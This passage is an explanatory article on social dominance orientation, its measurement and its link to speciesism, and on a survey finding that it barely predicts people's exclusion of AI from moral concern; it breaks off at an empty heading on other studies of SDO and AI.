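# Social dominance orientation as a predictor of excluding AI from moral concern

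## What does social dominance orientation measure, and how is moral exclusion measured?

Social dominance orientation (SDO) is a person's preference for hierarchy among social groups. Psychologists measure it with a short questionnaire. High scorers tend to be more prejudiced against ethnic minorities, immigrants, women and poor people, and they show less moral concern for animals. The evidence so far goes against a similar link between SDO and denying moral concern to robots and artificial intelligence (AI), including AI that might one day have feelings, though such a link was reasonable to expect. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) reports a survey that tested the idea directly, in which SDO hardly predicted who excluded AI. How strongly that result counts against a link depends on what the questionnaire measures and how researchers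 decide that a person has excluded something from moral concern.

### The scale and its versions

In *Social Dominance Orientation*, Pratto, Sidanius and colleagues (1994) introduced SDO as part of social dominance theory. According to the theory, societies limit conflict between groups by spreading beliefs that make inequality look justified, such as racism and meritocracy. Other beliefs, such as universal human rights, promote equality. People differ in which kind they accept, and Pratto and colleagues proposed SDO as the central trait behind this difference. They defined it as the wish to see one's own group "dominate and be superior to out-groups", then described it more broadly as a general preference for hierarchical over equal relations between groups. The difference between these two definitions later caused problems.

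SDO is also distinct from personal dominance, because a person can enjoy taking charge of a meeting and still want all ethnic groups to have the same standing. Pratto and colleagues therefore checked their scale against existing measures of personal dominance and treated the two as separate traits.

The social dominance orientation (SDO) scale has 14 statements, selected from more than 70 that were tested. Half are favorable to inequality ("Some groups of people are simply not the equals of others") and half are favorable to equality ("In an ideal world, all nations would be equal"). Respondents rate each statement from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). Because favoring equality counts as low SDO, the researcher subtracts each answer to the equality statements from 8, so that a 7 becomes a 1. The SDO score is then the average of all the answers, and ranges from 1 to 7. Using both kinds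 of statement reduces the effect of some people's tendency to agree with whatever they read.

The scale was reliable in samples of Californian students. Its internal consistency averaged .83, where a value near 1 means that the statements all rank people in the same way. When 25 students took it again three months later, their first and second scores correlated at .81. Sample averages lay between 2.3 and 3.1, well below the neutral point of 4, so a "high" scorer in such a sample is often someone who still objects to hierarchy, but less than the others do.

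The same article contains a 16-item version that later researchers call SDO6. It became the most widely used version, and its items refer more consistently to groups. For example, "Some people are just inferior to others" became a statement about inferior groups.

In *The Nature of Social Dominance Orientation* (2015), Ho, Sidanius and colleagues identified what they saw as two faults in SDO6 and replaced it with SDO7. Earlier analyses had suggested that SDO has two parts: support for dominance, the view that some groups should actively hold others down, and opposition to equality (anti-egalitarianism), a milder preference for unequal shares of power and resources. But every dominance statement in SDO6 favours hierarchy and every equality statement opposes it, so it was unclear whether the two parts were two attitudes or only two styles of wording. The second fault came from the double definition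 of 1994. Phrases such as "other groups" invite respondents to picture their own group on top.

Ho and colleagues wrote 70 new statements, tested a pool of 99 on 528 White Americans, and kept eight for each part, half worded in favour of hierarchy and half against. They also changed "Sometimes other groups must be kept in their place" to "Some groups of people must be kept in their place". Among 762 African Americans, those who identified more strongly with their ethnic group scored lower on the dominance items, and this correlation was stronger for the new items (−.21) than for the old ones (−.12). A measure of support for hierarchy itself would be expected to show this pattern, because hierarchy disadvantages low-status groups. The old and new scales still correlated at between .88 and .95 in four samples, so results from the two versions are broadly comparable.

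The example below uses an invented respondent to show how the scoring works. Its four statements come from the *SDO7 Scale* sheet by Ho, Sidanius and colleagues (2015), on which 1 means "strongly oppose", 4 "neutral" and 7 "strongly favor".

| Statement | Part | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some groups of people must be kept in their place. | Dominance | 3 | 3 |
| No one group should dominate in society. | Dominance, reversed | 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
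| We should not push for group equality. | Anti-egalitarianism | 5 | 5 |
| Group equality should be our ideal. | Anti-egalitarianism, reversed | 4 | 8 − 4 = 4 |

The average is 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5. The two dominance items average 2.5 and the two equality items 4.5, so this person dislikes holding groups down but is lukewarm about making them equal. Someone with the opposite pattern would also score 3.5. This matters when researchers report only the overall score, because Ho and colleagues found that the dominance half was generally the better predictor of old-fashioned racism and support for war, while the equality half better predicted opposition to welfare and affirmative action.

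None of the 16 statements mentions an animal or a machine, but Pratto and colleagues listed "humans versus other species" among the inequalities they expected high scorers to defend.

### A cause of prejudice, or a reflection of it?

Social dominance theorists regard SDO as a lasting disposition that produces prejudice. Their critics doubt this because the word "groups" in the questionnaire is vague, so respondents have to think of particular groups as they answer. If immigrants come to mind, the answers may only reflect what respondents already feel about immigrants. A correlation between SDO and hostility to immigrants would then come from measuring nearly the same attitude twice.

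Schmitt, Branscombe and Kappen (2003), in *Attitudes toward group-based inequality*, reported five studies in support of this view. In the first two, SDO scores reflected attitudes to whichever kind of inequality the context made prominent. In the other three, scores followed the interests of the respondents' groups, both when the researchers compared existing privileged and disadvantaged groups and when they manipulated a group's status. Turner and Reynolds (2003), in *Why social dominance theory has been falsified*, went further and declared social dominance theory inconsistent and empirically disconfirmed.

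The best evidence on whether SDO is distinct from prejudice comes from studies that follow the same people over time. Kteily, Sidanius and Levin (2011), in *Social dominance orientation*, used a panel of students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Among White students, SDO in 1996 predicted prejudice against several ethnic groups in 2000, even after the researchers controlled for prejudice in 1996. Feelings about those groups in 1996 did not predict SDO in 2000 after they controlled for earlier SDO. This difference would be hard to explain if SDO merely reflected prejudice.

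Longitudinal studies give mixed evidence on whether SDO causes prejudice. Bratt, Sidanius and Sheehy-Skeffington, in *Shaping the Development of Prejudice*, describe a study by Dhont and colleagues that covered only three months and found that prejudice affected later SDO more (.22) than SDO affected later prejudice (.09). They also point out that two measurements are too few to tell a real trend from random change. Using three waves of data from Norwegian adolescents and five from American students, they found that people kept their rank order on SDO and that SDO predicted changes in feelings towards other groups. Pehrson, Carvacho and Sibley (2017), in *Group differences in the legitimization of inequality*, analysed a five-year panel from New Zealand and found support for a causal role of SDO in hostile sexism but not in beliefs about ethnic hierarchy.

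An older Israeli study by Levin, which Bratt and colleagues also describe, suggests how both camps can be partly right. Jewish Israelis answered half of the SDO items in the context of relations between Ashkenazi and Mizrachi Jews, and the Ashkenazim, who have higher status, scored higher. The participants answered the other half after thinking about Jews and Arabs. Both Jewish groups then scored higher than before, and closer to each other. Yet people who scored high relative to others in the first context tended to do so in the second as well (a correlation of .56), so the change in context shifted the level of the scores but left much of the ranking in place. In *Social dominance orientation*, a review of three decades of work, Ho, Kteily and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that differences in SDO are substantially heritable, but that people's levels adapt to their circumstances and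 to where their group stands.

Calling SDO a predictor of an attitude means that knowing a person's SDO score improves a guess about that attitude. It does not imply that SDO came first or caused the attitude. A survey that measures SDO and moral concern at the same time cannot show whether a preference for hierarchy narrowed people's moral concern, the reverse happened, or something else, such as upbringing, shaped both. A near-zero result is somewhat easier to interpret because it leaves little association to explain, although two opposite influences could cancel out.

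### Measuring moral exclusion

Moral exclusion means placing a being outside the moral circle, the boundary around the beings whose interests a person thinks matter morally. The philosopher Peter Singer originally treated every being as either inside or outside the circle, and some questionnaires still work this way. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) describes one that asks people to select from a list the entities for which they feel morally obliged to show concern. Such lists have included babies, farm animals, robots and whole brain emulations (computer simulations of an entire brain).

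The Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES) allows for degrees. As Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Moral expansiveness short form*, explain, participants sort 30 entities into four zones:

- The inner circle (3 points) is for entities that deserve the highest concern and for whose treatment the participant feels personally responsible.
- The outer circle (2 points) is for those that deserve moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation.
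- The fringes (1 point) are for those that deserve minimal concern and to which the participant owes nothing.
- Outside the boundary (0 points) are entities for which concern would be "extreme or nonsensical".

A participant who puts a dolphin in the outer circle, a fish in the fringes and an apple tree outside gives them 2, 1 and 0 points. Total scores across all 30 entities can range from 0 to 90. Crimston and colleagues found that Americans gave family and friends an average of 2.90 points, the more sentient animals (dolphin, chimpanzee and cow) 1.30, and plants 1.05. Murderers, terrorists and child molesters received the lowest average, 0.46.

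A middling overall MES score can come from someone who gives every entity a little concern, or from someone who gives a few entities a great deal and excludes the rest. Only the second person has excluded anything in the strict sense. The choice of entities can also strengthen or weaken the apparent link between ideology and moral concern. Economic conservatives scored lower on the full MES (a correlation of −.25), but on a ten-entity short form the correlation was only −.08, too weak to distinguish from chance in that sample. Crimston and colleagues attributed the difference to dropping politically divisive entities such as refugees and terrorists. Neither version includes a robot or an AI, so researchers who want to study them have to add them.

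Scope-of-justice items measure whether respondents think moral rules apply to a group at all. Pauketat gives an example from a scale that Opotow published in 1993: "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to [Muslims] too." Researchers have replaced the group in brackets with Jews, Roma and insects. Weaker agreement indicates greater exclusion. However, fairness is a narrower idea than concern. Many people who would object to kicking a dog might find it odd to talk of treating dogs fairly, and they would appear more exclusionary on this measure than on the MES.

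Speciesism and substratism are two further attitudes that can lie behind exclusion. Speciesism is assigning different moral worth to beings because of their species. Substratism is assigning lower moral worth to artificial beings because they are not made of biological material. Neither term fits every case of exclusion. For example, someone who gives a chatbot no moral concern because it seems to feel nothing is judging its mind, whereas a substratist would rank it lower for being made of silicon even if it did feel.

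### Correlation, β and explained variance

Researchers relate SDO to these measures using a few standard statistics. A correlation (r) measures how closely two scores go together. It ranges from −1 (a perfect straight-line relation in which one score falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect straight-line relation in which both rise together). Psychologists often treat .10 as small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance (the differences between people) that the two scores have in common, so even a correlation of .50 leaves 75% of the variance unshared.

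Suppose SDO correlates at −.30 with concern for animals in a hypothetical survey, which means the two share 9% of their variance. SDO also correlates with political conservatism, which may itself be linked to concern for animals, so the researcher puts both predictors into one equation (a regression). The standardised coefficient, β, is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a predictor when the other predictors stay fixed. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. If β for SDO is −.20, people who score one standard deviation higher on SDO than others with the same politics will show, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation less concern for animals.

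Added explained variance is how much more of the variance in concern the equation explains with SDO than without it. If politics alone accounts for 10% of the variance, and politics and SDO together account for 13%, SDO has added 3 percentage points. That is much less than the 9% SDO shares with concern when taken alone, because politics already accounted for part of what SDO could explain.

Two halves of the same scale can differ widely in how strongly they predict an outcome. When Ho and colleagues used both halves of SDO7 to predict old-fashioned racism, β was .57 for support for dominance and −.06 for opposition to equality. Once they held support for dominance constant, opposition to equality added almost nothing to the prediction.

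## Why was the scale expected to predict who excludes AI?

Researchers expected SDO to predict the exclusion of AI because it already predicted how people regard other humans and animals. The argument runs as follows:

1. People who score high on SDO are more prejudiced against many different human groups, especially groups with low status.
2. They also show less moral concern for animals.
3. Robots and other AI systems are also nonhuman, and most people rank them below humans.
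4. High scorers should therefore be readier than low scorers to deny moral concern to AI.

Surveys support the claims about human groups and animals, but the conclusion also depends on the assumption that AI resembles animals in the relevant way. SDO might predict attitudes to animals for a reason that does not apply to machines.

### A shared root for ethnic prejudice and speciesism

The Social Dominance Human-Animal Relations Model gives the fullest account of why SDO should matter for animals. In *Common Ideological Roots of Speciesism and Generalized Ethnic Prejudice* (2016), Dhont, Hodson and Leite proposed that ethnic prejudice and speciesism go together because both grow out of a desire for group dominance. They started from a claim in social dominance theory that SDO expresses support for group dominance "regardless of the manner in which these groups are defined". They argued that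 people divide humans from animals much as they divide their own nation from others, and that animals are perhaps the clearest case of a low-status outgroup.

The model predicts that people who are more prejudiced against ethnic minorities will also be more speciesist, and that this correlation will shrink towards zero once researchers hold SDO constant. Sidanius and colleagues had applied the same reasoning to racism and political conservatism in 1996, and found that the correlation between them largely disappeared after accounting for SDO.

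Dhont and colleagues surveyed 118 Belgian psychology students, 198 British people (mostly students, with some of their parents) and 573 White Americans from an online platform. Their measures of ethnic prejudice included how favourably participants felt towards groups such as Muslims and Black people. The speciesism items covered practices such as hunting, animal testing, the fur trade and factory farming. The table also includes an earlier study of Canadian undergraduates by some of the same researchers.

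| Sample | People | SDO and ethnic prejudice | SDO and speciesism | Prejudice and speciesism | Prejudice and speciesism, SDO held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 191 | .45 | .56 | .34 | .12 |
| Belgium | 118 | .56 | .40 | .32 | .13 |
| Britain | 198 | .53 | .37 | .19 | .00 |
| United States | 573 | .42 | .40 | .21 | .04 |
| Average | 1,080 | .46 | .43 | .24 | .06 |

The averages show roughly how the link shrinks. If SDO were the only thing connecting the two attitudes, the correlation between them would equal the product of SDO's correlations with each, .46 × .43, or about .20. The observed correlation was .24, which leaves about .04. Dividing this remainder by a correction for the variance that SDO has already explained in each attitude gives the correlation with SDO held constant:

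(.24 − .46 × .43) ÷ √[(1 − .46²) × (1 − .43²)] ≈ .05

Dhont and colleagues' average across the four samples was almost the same. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −.004 to .116, so prejudice and speciesism may still have a small connection that SDO does not explain.

Dhont and colleagues also tested the reverse explanation, that people high in SDO devalue animals only because they are prejudiced against minorities. The data did not fit this explanation, since SDO still correlated with speciesism at .28 in Belgium, .32 in Britain and .35 in the United States when ethnic prejudice was held constant. However, these surveys measured each person only once, so prejudice against minorities could still have raised people's SDO, which then made them more speciesist.

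The main alternative to SDO as a predictor was right-wing authoritarianism, a combination of deference to authority, attachment to convention and hostility to people who break with it. When Dhont and colleagues entered both traits together, SDO predicted speciesism in all three countries and authoritarianism did not. In the American sample, SDO still predicted speciesism after controlling for political conservatism, which was also an independent predictor. SDO alone accounted for about 18% of the variance in speciesism across the four samples, a substantial share for one trait, but most of the differences between people remained unexplained.

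It is less clear why high scorers devalue animals. They may simply want humans to dominate other species, or they may be defending a hierarchy among people. Prejudiced people often liken the groups they despise to animals, and the comparison loses its force if animals have a higher standing. Dhont and colleagues thought both motives might operate, and cited a related finding by Milfont and Sibley on the environment. SDO predicted support for a new mining operation when only high-status groups would benefit, but not when low-status groups would gain as well.

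This uncertainty affects the analogy with AI. A general wish to dominate nonhumans could easily extend to robots, but someone who mainly wants to keep certain people at the bottom would have less reason to care about robots' standing, unless raising it also changed the ranking of human groups.

### Tests with other measures and in other countries

Some of the speciesism items in these surveys mix moral views with factual ones. For example, one item is the claim that continued animal research will be necessary to conquer diseases such as cancer. A person could believe this and still think that animals matter as much as humans. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, tried to avoid such items. Their six-item Speciesism Scale includes statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans". People's scores on the scale are stable. When 333 participants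 retook it after four weeks, the two sets of scores correlated at .88.

In a sample of 242 Americans, speciesism on the new scale correlated with SDO at .42, almost exactly the average that Dhont and colleagues had found with their older items. The result does not seem to depend on how researchers word the questions about animals. Controlling for SDO reduced the correlation between speciesism and racism from .32 to .01, and between speciesism and homophobia from .17 to .04.

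Sexism fitted the model less well, because its correlation with speciesism fell from .41 to .20 when Caviola and colleagues controlled for SDO but remained statistically significant. SDO therefore does not explain everything that speciesism shares with other prejudices. Empathic concern, the tendency to feel for others in difficulty, correlated with speciesism slightly more strongly than SDO did (−.46), and the correlation was still −.31 after they controlled for SDO. They concluded that empathy can lead people to reject speciesism independently of SDO.

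*Social dominance orientation predicts lower moral condemnation of causing harm to animals* (Jarmakowski-Kostrzanowski and Radkiewicz, 2021) reports two Polish studies that measured judgments of particular acts of harm instead of general attitudes. Researchers interviewed a representative sample of 400 adults in their homes for the first study and surveyed another 324 online for the second. Participants read short descriptions of people harming animals, four in the first study and thirteen in the second, and rated how wrong each act was from 1 to 5. With authoritarianism held constant, participants higher in SDO condemned the acts less in both studies (β = −.21 and −.30). Authoritarianism was associated with slightly stronger condemnation in the first study (β = .14) and had no detectable effect in the second.

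These differences in condemnation were small in absolute terms. The average ratings were 4.29 and 4.78 out of 5, so nearly everyone condemned the harm. People one standard deviation higher in SDO gave ratings only a little over a tenth of a point lower on average. High SDO scorers in these samples were not indifferent to cruelty, and a rating scale with more room at the top might have separated them more clearly from everyone else.

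Jarmakowski-Kostrzanowski and Radkiewicz used a theory by Duckitt and Sibley to explain why SDO mattered and authoritarianism did not. In this theory, SDO leads to prejudice against disadvantaged groups, whereas authoritarianism leads to prejudice against groups that seem to threaten social order or tradition. Animals have low status and don't threaten social order or tradition. Applying the animal findings to AI therefore assumes that people see AI as a subordinate and not mainly as a threat.

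Most of the earlier evidence came from students and online volunteers. In *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, Jaeger (2024) used much larger and more varied samples to test whether prejudice against people goes with a lower regard for animals. The first data set came from the 2008 European Values Survey and covered 56,759 people in 46 European countries. Respondents said whether they would object to a neighbour of another race, and how strongly they agreed that "humans were meant to rule over nature". Those who objected had 28% higher odds of agreeing more strongly, or 22% higher after Jaeger controlled for sex, age, education, income, religion and political orientation.

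The second data set came from 1,566 Dutch adults in 2012. Those who were more prejudiced against immigrants viewed meat from conventional farms more favourably, felt less discomfort about it and ate meat more often. Eight of the eleven associations that Jaeger examined remained after controls for demographic factors and politics, but the simple correlations rarely exceeded .20.

Neither the European nor the Dutch data set included SDO, so the results support the link between prejudice and the devaluation of animals but do not test whether SDO explains it. The European question is also an indirect measure, because it is about nature and does not mention animals. Jaeger adds that in a 2019 replication by Jackson, speciesism and prejudice against people remained significantly linked after controlling for SDO. SDO may therefore explain only part of the link.

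More recent work is also mixed. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* (Wilks, Sacchi and colleagues, 2026) studied 385 American adults. Some had given up meat before the age of ten although their families ate it, some had grown up in families with other vegetarians, and the rest had eaten meat as children. A preregistered analysis that controlled for political orientation, sex and religion found no reliable difference in SDO between the groups (p = .165, so differences at least this large would appear about one time in six even if diet and SDO were unrelated).

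In the same analysis, the groups differed clearly in speciesism. On a scale from 1 to 7, the meat eaters averaged 2.19, the family vegetarians 1.51 and those who had chosen the diet themselves 1.29. However, Wilks and colleagues report in their abstract that both vegetarian groups were lower in SDO than the meat eaters, so the finding seems to depend on the analysis. Their participants were also unusually liberal, averaging 7.4 on a scale where 9 means "very liberal". With few conservatives, the sample probably included few people with high SDO. The study is weak evidence against a link, but it shows that groups can differ in speciesism without differing much in SDO.

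### Human supremacy beliefs

Human supremacy beliefs are more specific than SDO and often predict concern for animals better. People who hold them think that humans rank above other animals and may rightly use them. One item in the usual questionnaire is that an animal's life is "just not of equal value" to a human's. These beliefs resemble SDO in form, but they concern the ranking of species instead of human groups.

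Krings, Dhont and Salmen (2021), in *The Moral Divide Between High- and Low-Status Animals*, asked 254 British adults to rate from 1 to 7 how far they felt morally obliged to show concern for various animals. Companion animals such as dogs received more concern than food animals such as pigs. The gap was 0.72 points among people whose supremacy beliefs were one standard deviation below average and 1.36 points among those one standard deviation above. Supremacy beliefs still predicted the size of the gap when Krings and colleagues controlled for SDO, gender and diet. An earlier survey of 196 people showed a similar pattern but did not measure SDO.

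The simple correlations from the larger survey show how the two attitudes differ:

| Concern for | Correlation with human supremacy beliefs | Correlation with SDO |
|---|---|---|
| Food animals (e.g. pigs) | −.42 | −.21 |
| Companion animals (e.g. dogs) | −.27 | −.24 |
| Appealing wild animals (e.g. dolphins) | −.32 | −.29 |
| Unappealing wild animals (e.g. snakes) | −.40 | −.29 |

SDO and supremacy beliefs correlated at .32, so they shared only about 10% of their variance. Lower concern for food animals correlated twice as strongly with supremacy beliefs as with SDO. SDO was also associated with lower concern for dogs about as strongly as for pigs, although a preference for hierarchy might be expected to reduce concern mainly for low-status animals.

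These figures also give a more realistic estimate of the correlation to expect for AI. The correlations above .40 come from speciesism questionnaires, in which people say whether they endorse the unequal treatment of animals. When researchers asked directly about moral concern or the wrongness of harm, SDO's correlations were between about −.20 and −.30. If people think about AI as they think about animals, the correlation in a survey of moral concern for AI should be in that range.

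In *Longitudinal Effects of Human Supremacy Beliefs and Vegetarianism Threat on Moral Exclusion*, Leite, Dhont and Hodson asked 219 Americans twice, 16 months apart, to select from a list the animals for which they felt obliged to show concern. At the start, 90% selected dogs, 51% pigs and 29% snails. Stronger belief in human supremacy at the start predicted that people would later select fewer animals in all four categories (β between −.18 and −.25), even after the researchers accounted for each person's earlier choices. Those earlier choices did not predict later supremacy beliefs.

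This pattern would be expected if supremacy beliefs lead people to exclude animals, but with only two measurements, stable differences between people could also explain it. Leite and colleagues did not include SDO in the analysis, so their study does not show whether a general preference for hierarchy has the same effect over time.

### Politics and the choice of entities

Research on the MES gives another reason for caution. Economic conservatism was linked to lower scores on the full scale, but the link nearly disappeared on the short form, even though that version still includes four nonhuman entities among its ten: a dolphin, a fish, an apple tree and an old-growth forest.

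The contrast is less clear for social conservatism, which correlated at −.18 with the full scale and −.11 with the short form. Crimston and colleagues randomly assigned 518 people to one of the two versions, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance in samples of that size.

Crimston and colleagues, whose study produced these correlations, measured conservatism with two single questions and did not measure SDO, so their results bear on SDO only through its overlap with political ideology. The results do suggest that a total score across many entities is a poor guide to the score for any one of them. A link between SDO and a total that included refugees, pigs and robots could come entirely from the refugees and pigs. A test of the analogy therefore needs a separate score for AI.

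### From speciesism to substratism

In a 2021 review of psychological research relevant to artificial sentience, Pauketat extended the reasoning about speciesism to substratism. Both involve assigning a being less moral worth because of the category it belongs to. If a preference for hierarchy helps explain why people devalue other species, it might also help explain why they devalue artificial beings.

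The inference gave researchers a hypothesis to test, but two attitudes with similar definitions are not necessarily held by the same people. Even for attitudes toward animals, where the evidence for SDO is strongest, supremacy beliefs and empathy predict differences that SDO does not.

Pauketat works at the Sentience Institute, a research organisation whose stated aim is to widen the moral circle. Identifying a cause that different prejudices share would help with that aim. Dhont and colleagues had suggested that lowering people's SDO, for instance through positive contact with other groups, might reduce both ethnic prejudice and speciesism. If SDO also contributed to substratism, the same measures could make people more willing to extend moral concern to AI.

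## What happened when the scale was tested on AI?

Pauketat and Anthis tested the hypothesis on American adults and found that SDO predicted almost none of the differences in how people regarded AI. They had registered the hypothesis and their analysis plan in advance, so they could not have chosen the analysis to suit the result.

### How the survey worked

Pauketat and Anthis recruited 300 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. They analysed the answers of the 283 who passed an attention check. Six in ten were women, and the average age was 34. Participants first read a definition of "robots/AI" as intelligent entities built by humans, with or without a body, that may exist now or in the future. The examples were robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving computer programs.

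Some questions referred to AI "in 2021", so the answers predate ChatGPT. On average, participants came across robots or AI only a few times a year, in person or in the media, and many were probably judging something they knew mainly from fiction.

The SDO score came from four statements, such as "Having some groups on top really benefits everybody", which participants rated from 1 to 7. Its internal consistency was .84, which is good for such a short scale. The survey had nine outcomes, and Pauketat and Anthis reported the results for three of them in full:

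- **Scope of justice** is the most direct measure of moral exclusion. Participants rated three statements, including one that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too. Higher scores mean more exclusion. The average was 5.00 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.64, so most people leaned towards excluding AI but they differed a good deal.
- **Future mind perception** is how far participants expected future AI to think and feel, from 0 to 100. Someone can expect AI to have feelings and still not care about them, so this is a belief closely related to moral concern and not concern itself.
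- **Moral expansiveness** is the total score on a 12-entity version of the MES. Only two of the entities were a robot and an AI. The rest included a family member, a refugee, a chicken and a coral reef, which makes the total a poor test of attitudes to AI.

The other outcomes included support for AI rights and donations from a $2 bonus. Most donors chose an animal or wildlife charity, so the donations provide little evidence about attitudes toward AI.

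Pauketat and Anthis added the predictors to their equations in six steps. The first step contained demographics, including age, income, religion, diet and political orientation. They added SDO in the third step, along with sci-fi fan identity (how strongly people identify as science fiction fans). Each β below comes from the step in which the predictor was first added, so it accounts for the other predictors in that step and earlier ones, but not later ones. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

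| Step | Predictor | Scope of justice (exclusion) | Future mind perception | Moral expansiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Future orientation (planning ahead) | .05 | −.01 | .02 |
| 2 | Construal level (thinking abstractly) | .00 | −.01 | .19* |
| 3 | **SDO** | **.02** | **−.10** | **−.02** |
| 3 | Sci-fi fan identity | −.36* | .30* | .07 |
| 4 | Human-centric norms (friends and family put humans first) | .15* | −.03 | −.09 |
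| 4 | Anthropomorphism (seeing human-like minds in nonhumans) | −.07 | .08 | .07 |
| 4 | Global citizenship | −.16 | .16 | .23* |
| 4 | Openness to experience | .04 | .01 | −.05 |
| 4 | Techno-animism (belief that technology can have a spirit) | −.38* | .28* | .02 |
| 5 | Affinity for technology | −.04 | −.02 | .11 |
| 5 | Substratism | .48* | −.30* | −.18 |
| 5 | Human–AI overlap (seeing humans and AI as connected) | −.15* | .18* | .00 |
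| 5 | Realistic threat (to jobs, resources or safety) | .06 | −.10 | .02 |
| 5 | Identity threat (to what makes humans distinctive) | .01 | .13 | .07 |
| 6 | Positive emotions towards AI | −.29* | .19* | .08 |
| 6 | Negative emotions towards AI | −.05 | −.01 | .09 |

A person one standard deviation higher in SDO scored about 0.03 points higher on the seven-point exclusion scale, a negligible difference. The largest of the three SDO coefficients, for future mind perception, amounts to a little over two points out of 100. None of the three was statistically significant.

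SDO and sci-fi fan identity together explained 11 percentage points more of the variance in scope of justice than the earlier predictors had. The published figures show how little of this belongs to SDO. The variance that a predictor adds on its own equals t² × (1 − R²) ÷ df. Here t is the coefficient divided by its standard error, R² is the share of variance explained by all the predictors so far, and df is roughly the number of participants minus the number of predictors. The two results are:

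- SDO: 0.32² × (1 − .24) ÷ 263 ≈ .0003, or 0.03 percentage points
- Sci-fi fan identity: 6.17² × (1 − .24) ÷ 263 ≈ .11, or 11 percentage points

This comparison makes it unlikely that scope of justice was too noisy to predict, and by the last step the predictors explained 70% of its variance. They explained only 17% of the variance in moral expansiveness, and even substratism was no longer a significant predictor of it after the correction. SDO's near-zero result for moral expansiveness is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis.

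### Does substratism only restate the outcome?

Substratism was the strongest predictor of exclusion, but it was measured with statements very similar to the outcome. One of the six is "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans". Someone who agrees with this will often doubt that fairness applies to artificial beings, so a strong association between the two answers is unsurprising.

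The substratism statement ranks AI below humans, whereas the scope of justice outcome concerns whether fairness applies to AI at all. A person could accept the ranking and still object to treating an artificial being unfairly, just as many people rank dogs below children but want both protected from cruelty. Substratism also predicted future mind perception (β = −.30), and those questions involve no moral ranking. The similar wording probably inflates substratism's coefficient of .48 for scope of justice, but is unlikely to account for all of it.

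A milder version of the objection applies to positive emotions, because that score included compassion and respect for AI. The objection does not apply to sci-fi fan identity, because a statement such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan" has no moral content, yet the scale predicted exclusion well.

The overlap between the substratism scale and the outcome cannot explain why SDO failed as a predictor. Substratism entered the analysis two steps after SDO, so it could not have accounted for any variance that SDO would otherwise have explained. If the substratism scale measures much the same thing as the outcome, it also provides a second test of the hypothesis. SDO correlated with substratism at .16, so the two shared about 2.6% of their variance. The correlation was statistically significant and in the expected direction, but weaker than Pauketat and Anthis had expected.

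The substratism statement quoted above is almost identical to one on Caviola and colleagues' Speciesism Scale, with artificial beings in place of animals. SDO had correlated with that scale at .42 in a sample of 242 Americans. If SDO's true correlations with speciesism and substratism were equal, samples of these sizes would show a gap this large only about once in a thousand times. Random error alone is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, though the samples may have differed in other ways.

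### How large an effect could the survey have missed?

A result that is not statistically significant can still leave room for a real effect. Pauketat and Anthis gave a 95% confidence interval for each coefficient in the original units of the scales. Multiplying each limit by the standard deviation of SDO (1.27) and dividing by that of the outcome converts it to β. For scope of justice, the limits are:

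- Lower: −0.16 × 1.27 ÷ 1.64 ≈ −.12
- Upper: 0.22 × 1.27 ÷ 1.64 ≈ .17

The same conversion gives a range from about −.25 to .04 for future mind perception and from −.18 to .14 for moral expansiveness.

In the studies of animals, SDO's links with moral concern and with condemnation of harm were mostly between .20 and .30 in size. The range for scope of justice excludes an effect that large but includes a smaller one. The range for future mind perception includes a modest effect in the expected direction, so people high in SDO may be somewhat less inclined to believe that future AI will have a mind, even if they are no more willing than others to deny it fairness.

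The sample was too small to detect weaker effects reliably. Pauketat and Anthis chose its size to detect a small to medium effect of all the predictors together, which is easier than detecting the contribution of one. The width of the confidence intervals implies that the survey had about an 80% chance of detecting a true β of .21 for SDO, about a 50% chance for .15, and about a 25% chance for .10.

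If SDO makes people slightly more substratist, and substratism makes them exclude AI, then SDO could plausibly have an effect of about .08 on excluding AI, which is the product of the two associations (.16 × .48). The survey could easily have missed an effect of that size. It would account for less than 1% of the differences between people in how much they exclude AI.

Controlling for politics first may also have hidden part of SDO's association with exclusion. SDO overlaps with conservatism, and more conservative participants excluded AI somewhat more (β = .17), although this result narrowly lost significance after the correction. If SDO and conservatism correlated at .50 in this sample, the simple correlation between SDO and exclusion would be about .02 + .50 × .16, or .10, ignoring the other predictors. (The .16 is the coefficient for politics, slightly reduced to allow for SDO.) Controlling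 for politics could therefore have hidden a weak association, but probably not a strong one. This difference in controls also affects much of the animal evidence less than it might seem to, since Dhont and colleagues found that SDO still predicted speciesism in their American sample after they controlled for conservatism.

### Were the participants too egalitarian?

The average SDO score was only 2.26, and the sample leaned liberal, averaging 2.96 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). SDO could still be a predictor, because a correlation depends on how much people's scores differ, and the standard deviation of 1.27 was not unusually small.

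These scores can be compared with those from other studies that pair SDO with AI or robots. *Technically in Love* (Leshner, 2021) surveyed 212 Canadian undergraduates, whose average score was much higher (3.66), though the standard deviation was almost the same (1.29). Scores varied less among the 95 participants in *We, Them, and It* (Weiß, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020), with a standard deviation of 0.83. *‘It wasn’t me’* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024) had the widest spread, 1.73, but its 263 computer programmers answered only the items about opposition to equality.

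Measurement error and a limited spread of scores both weaken correlations, and standard formulas estimate by how much. Correcting for measurement error, using the two scales' reliabilities (.84 and .89), raises the correlation between SDO and substratism from .16 to about .19. If SDO scores had also varied as much as they did among the programmers, the correlation would be about .25, still well below the uncorrected .42 for speciesism.

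The low average SDO score also limits the conclusion. If scores followed a bell curve, only about one participant in ten would have been above the neutral point of 4. The survey therefore mostly compared people who strongly reject hierarchy with people who mildly reject it, and an association that appears only among firm supporters of hierarchy would have been hard to detect. Four statements are also too few to show with much confidence whether one half of the scale predicts exclusion better than the other.

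### Other studies of SDO and AI

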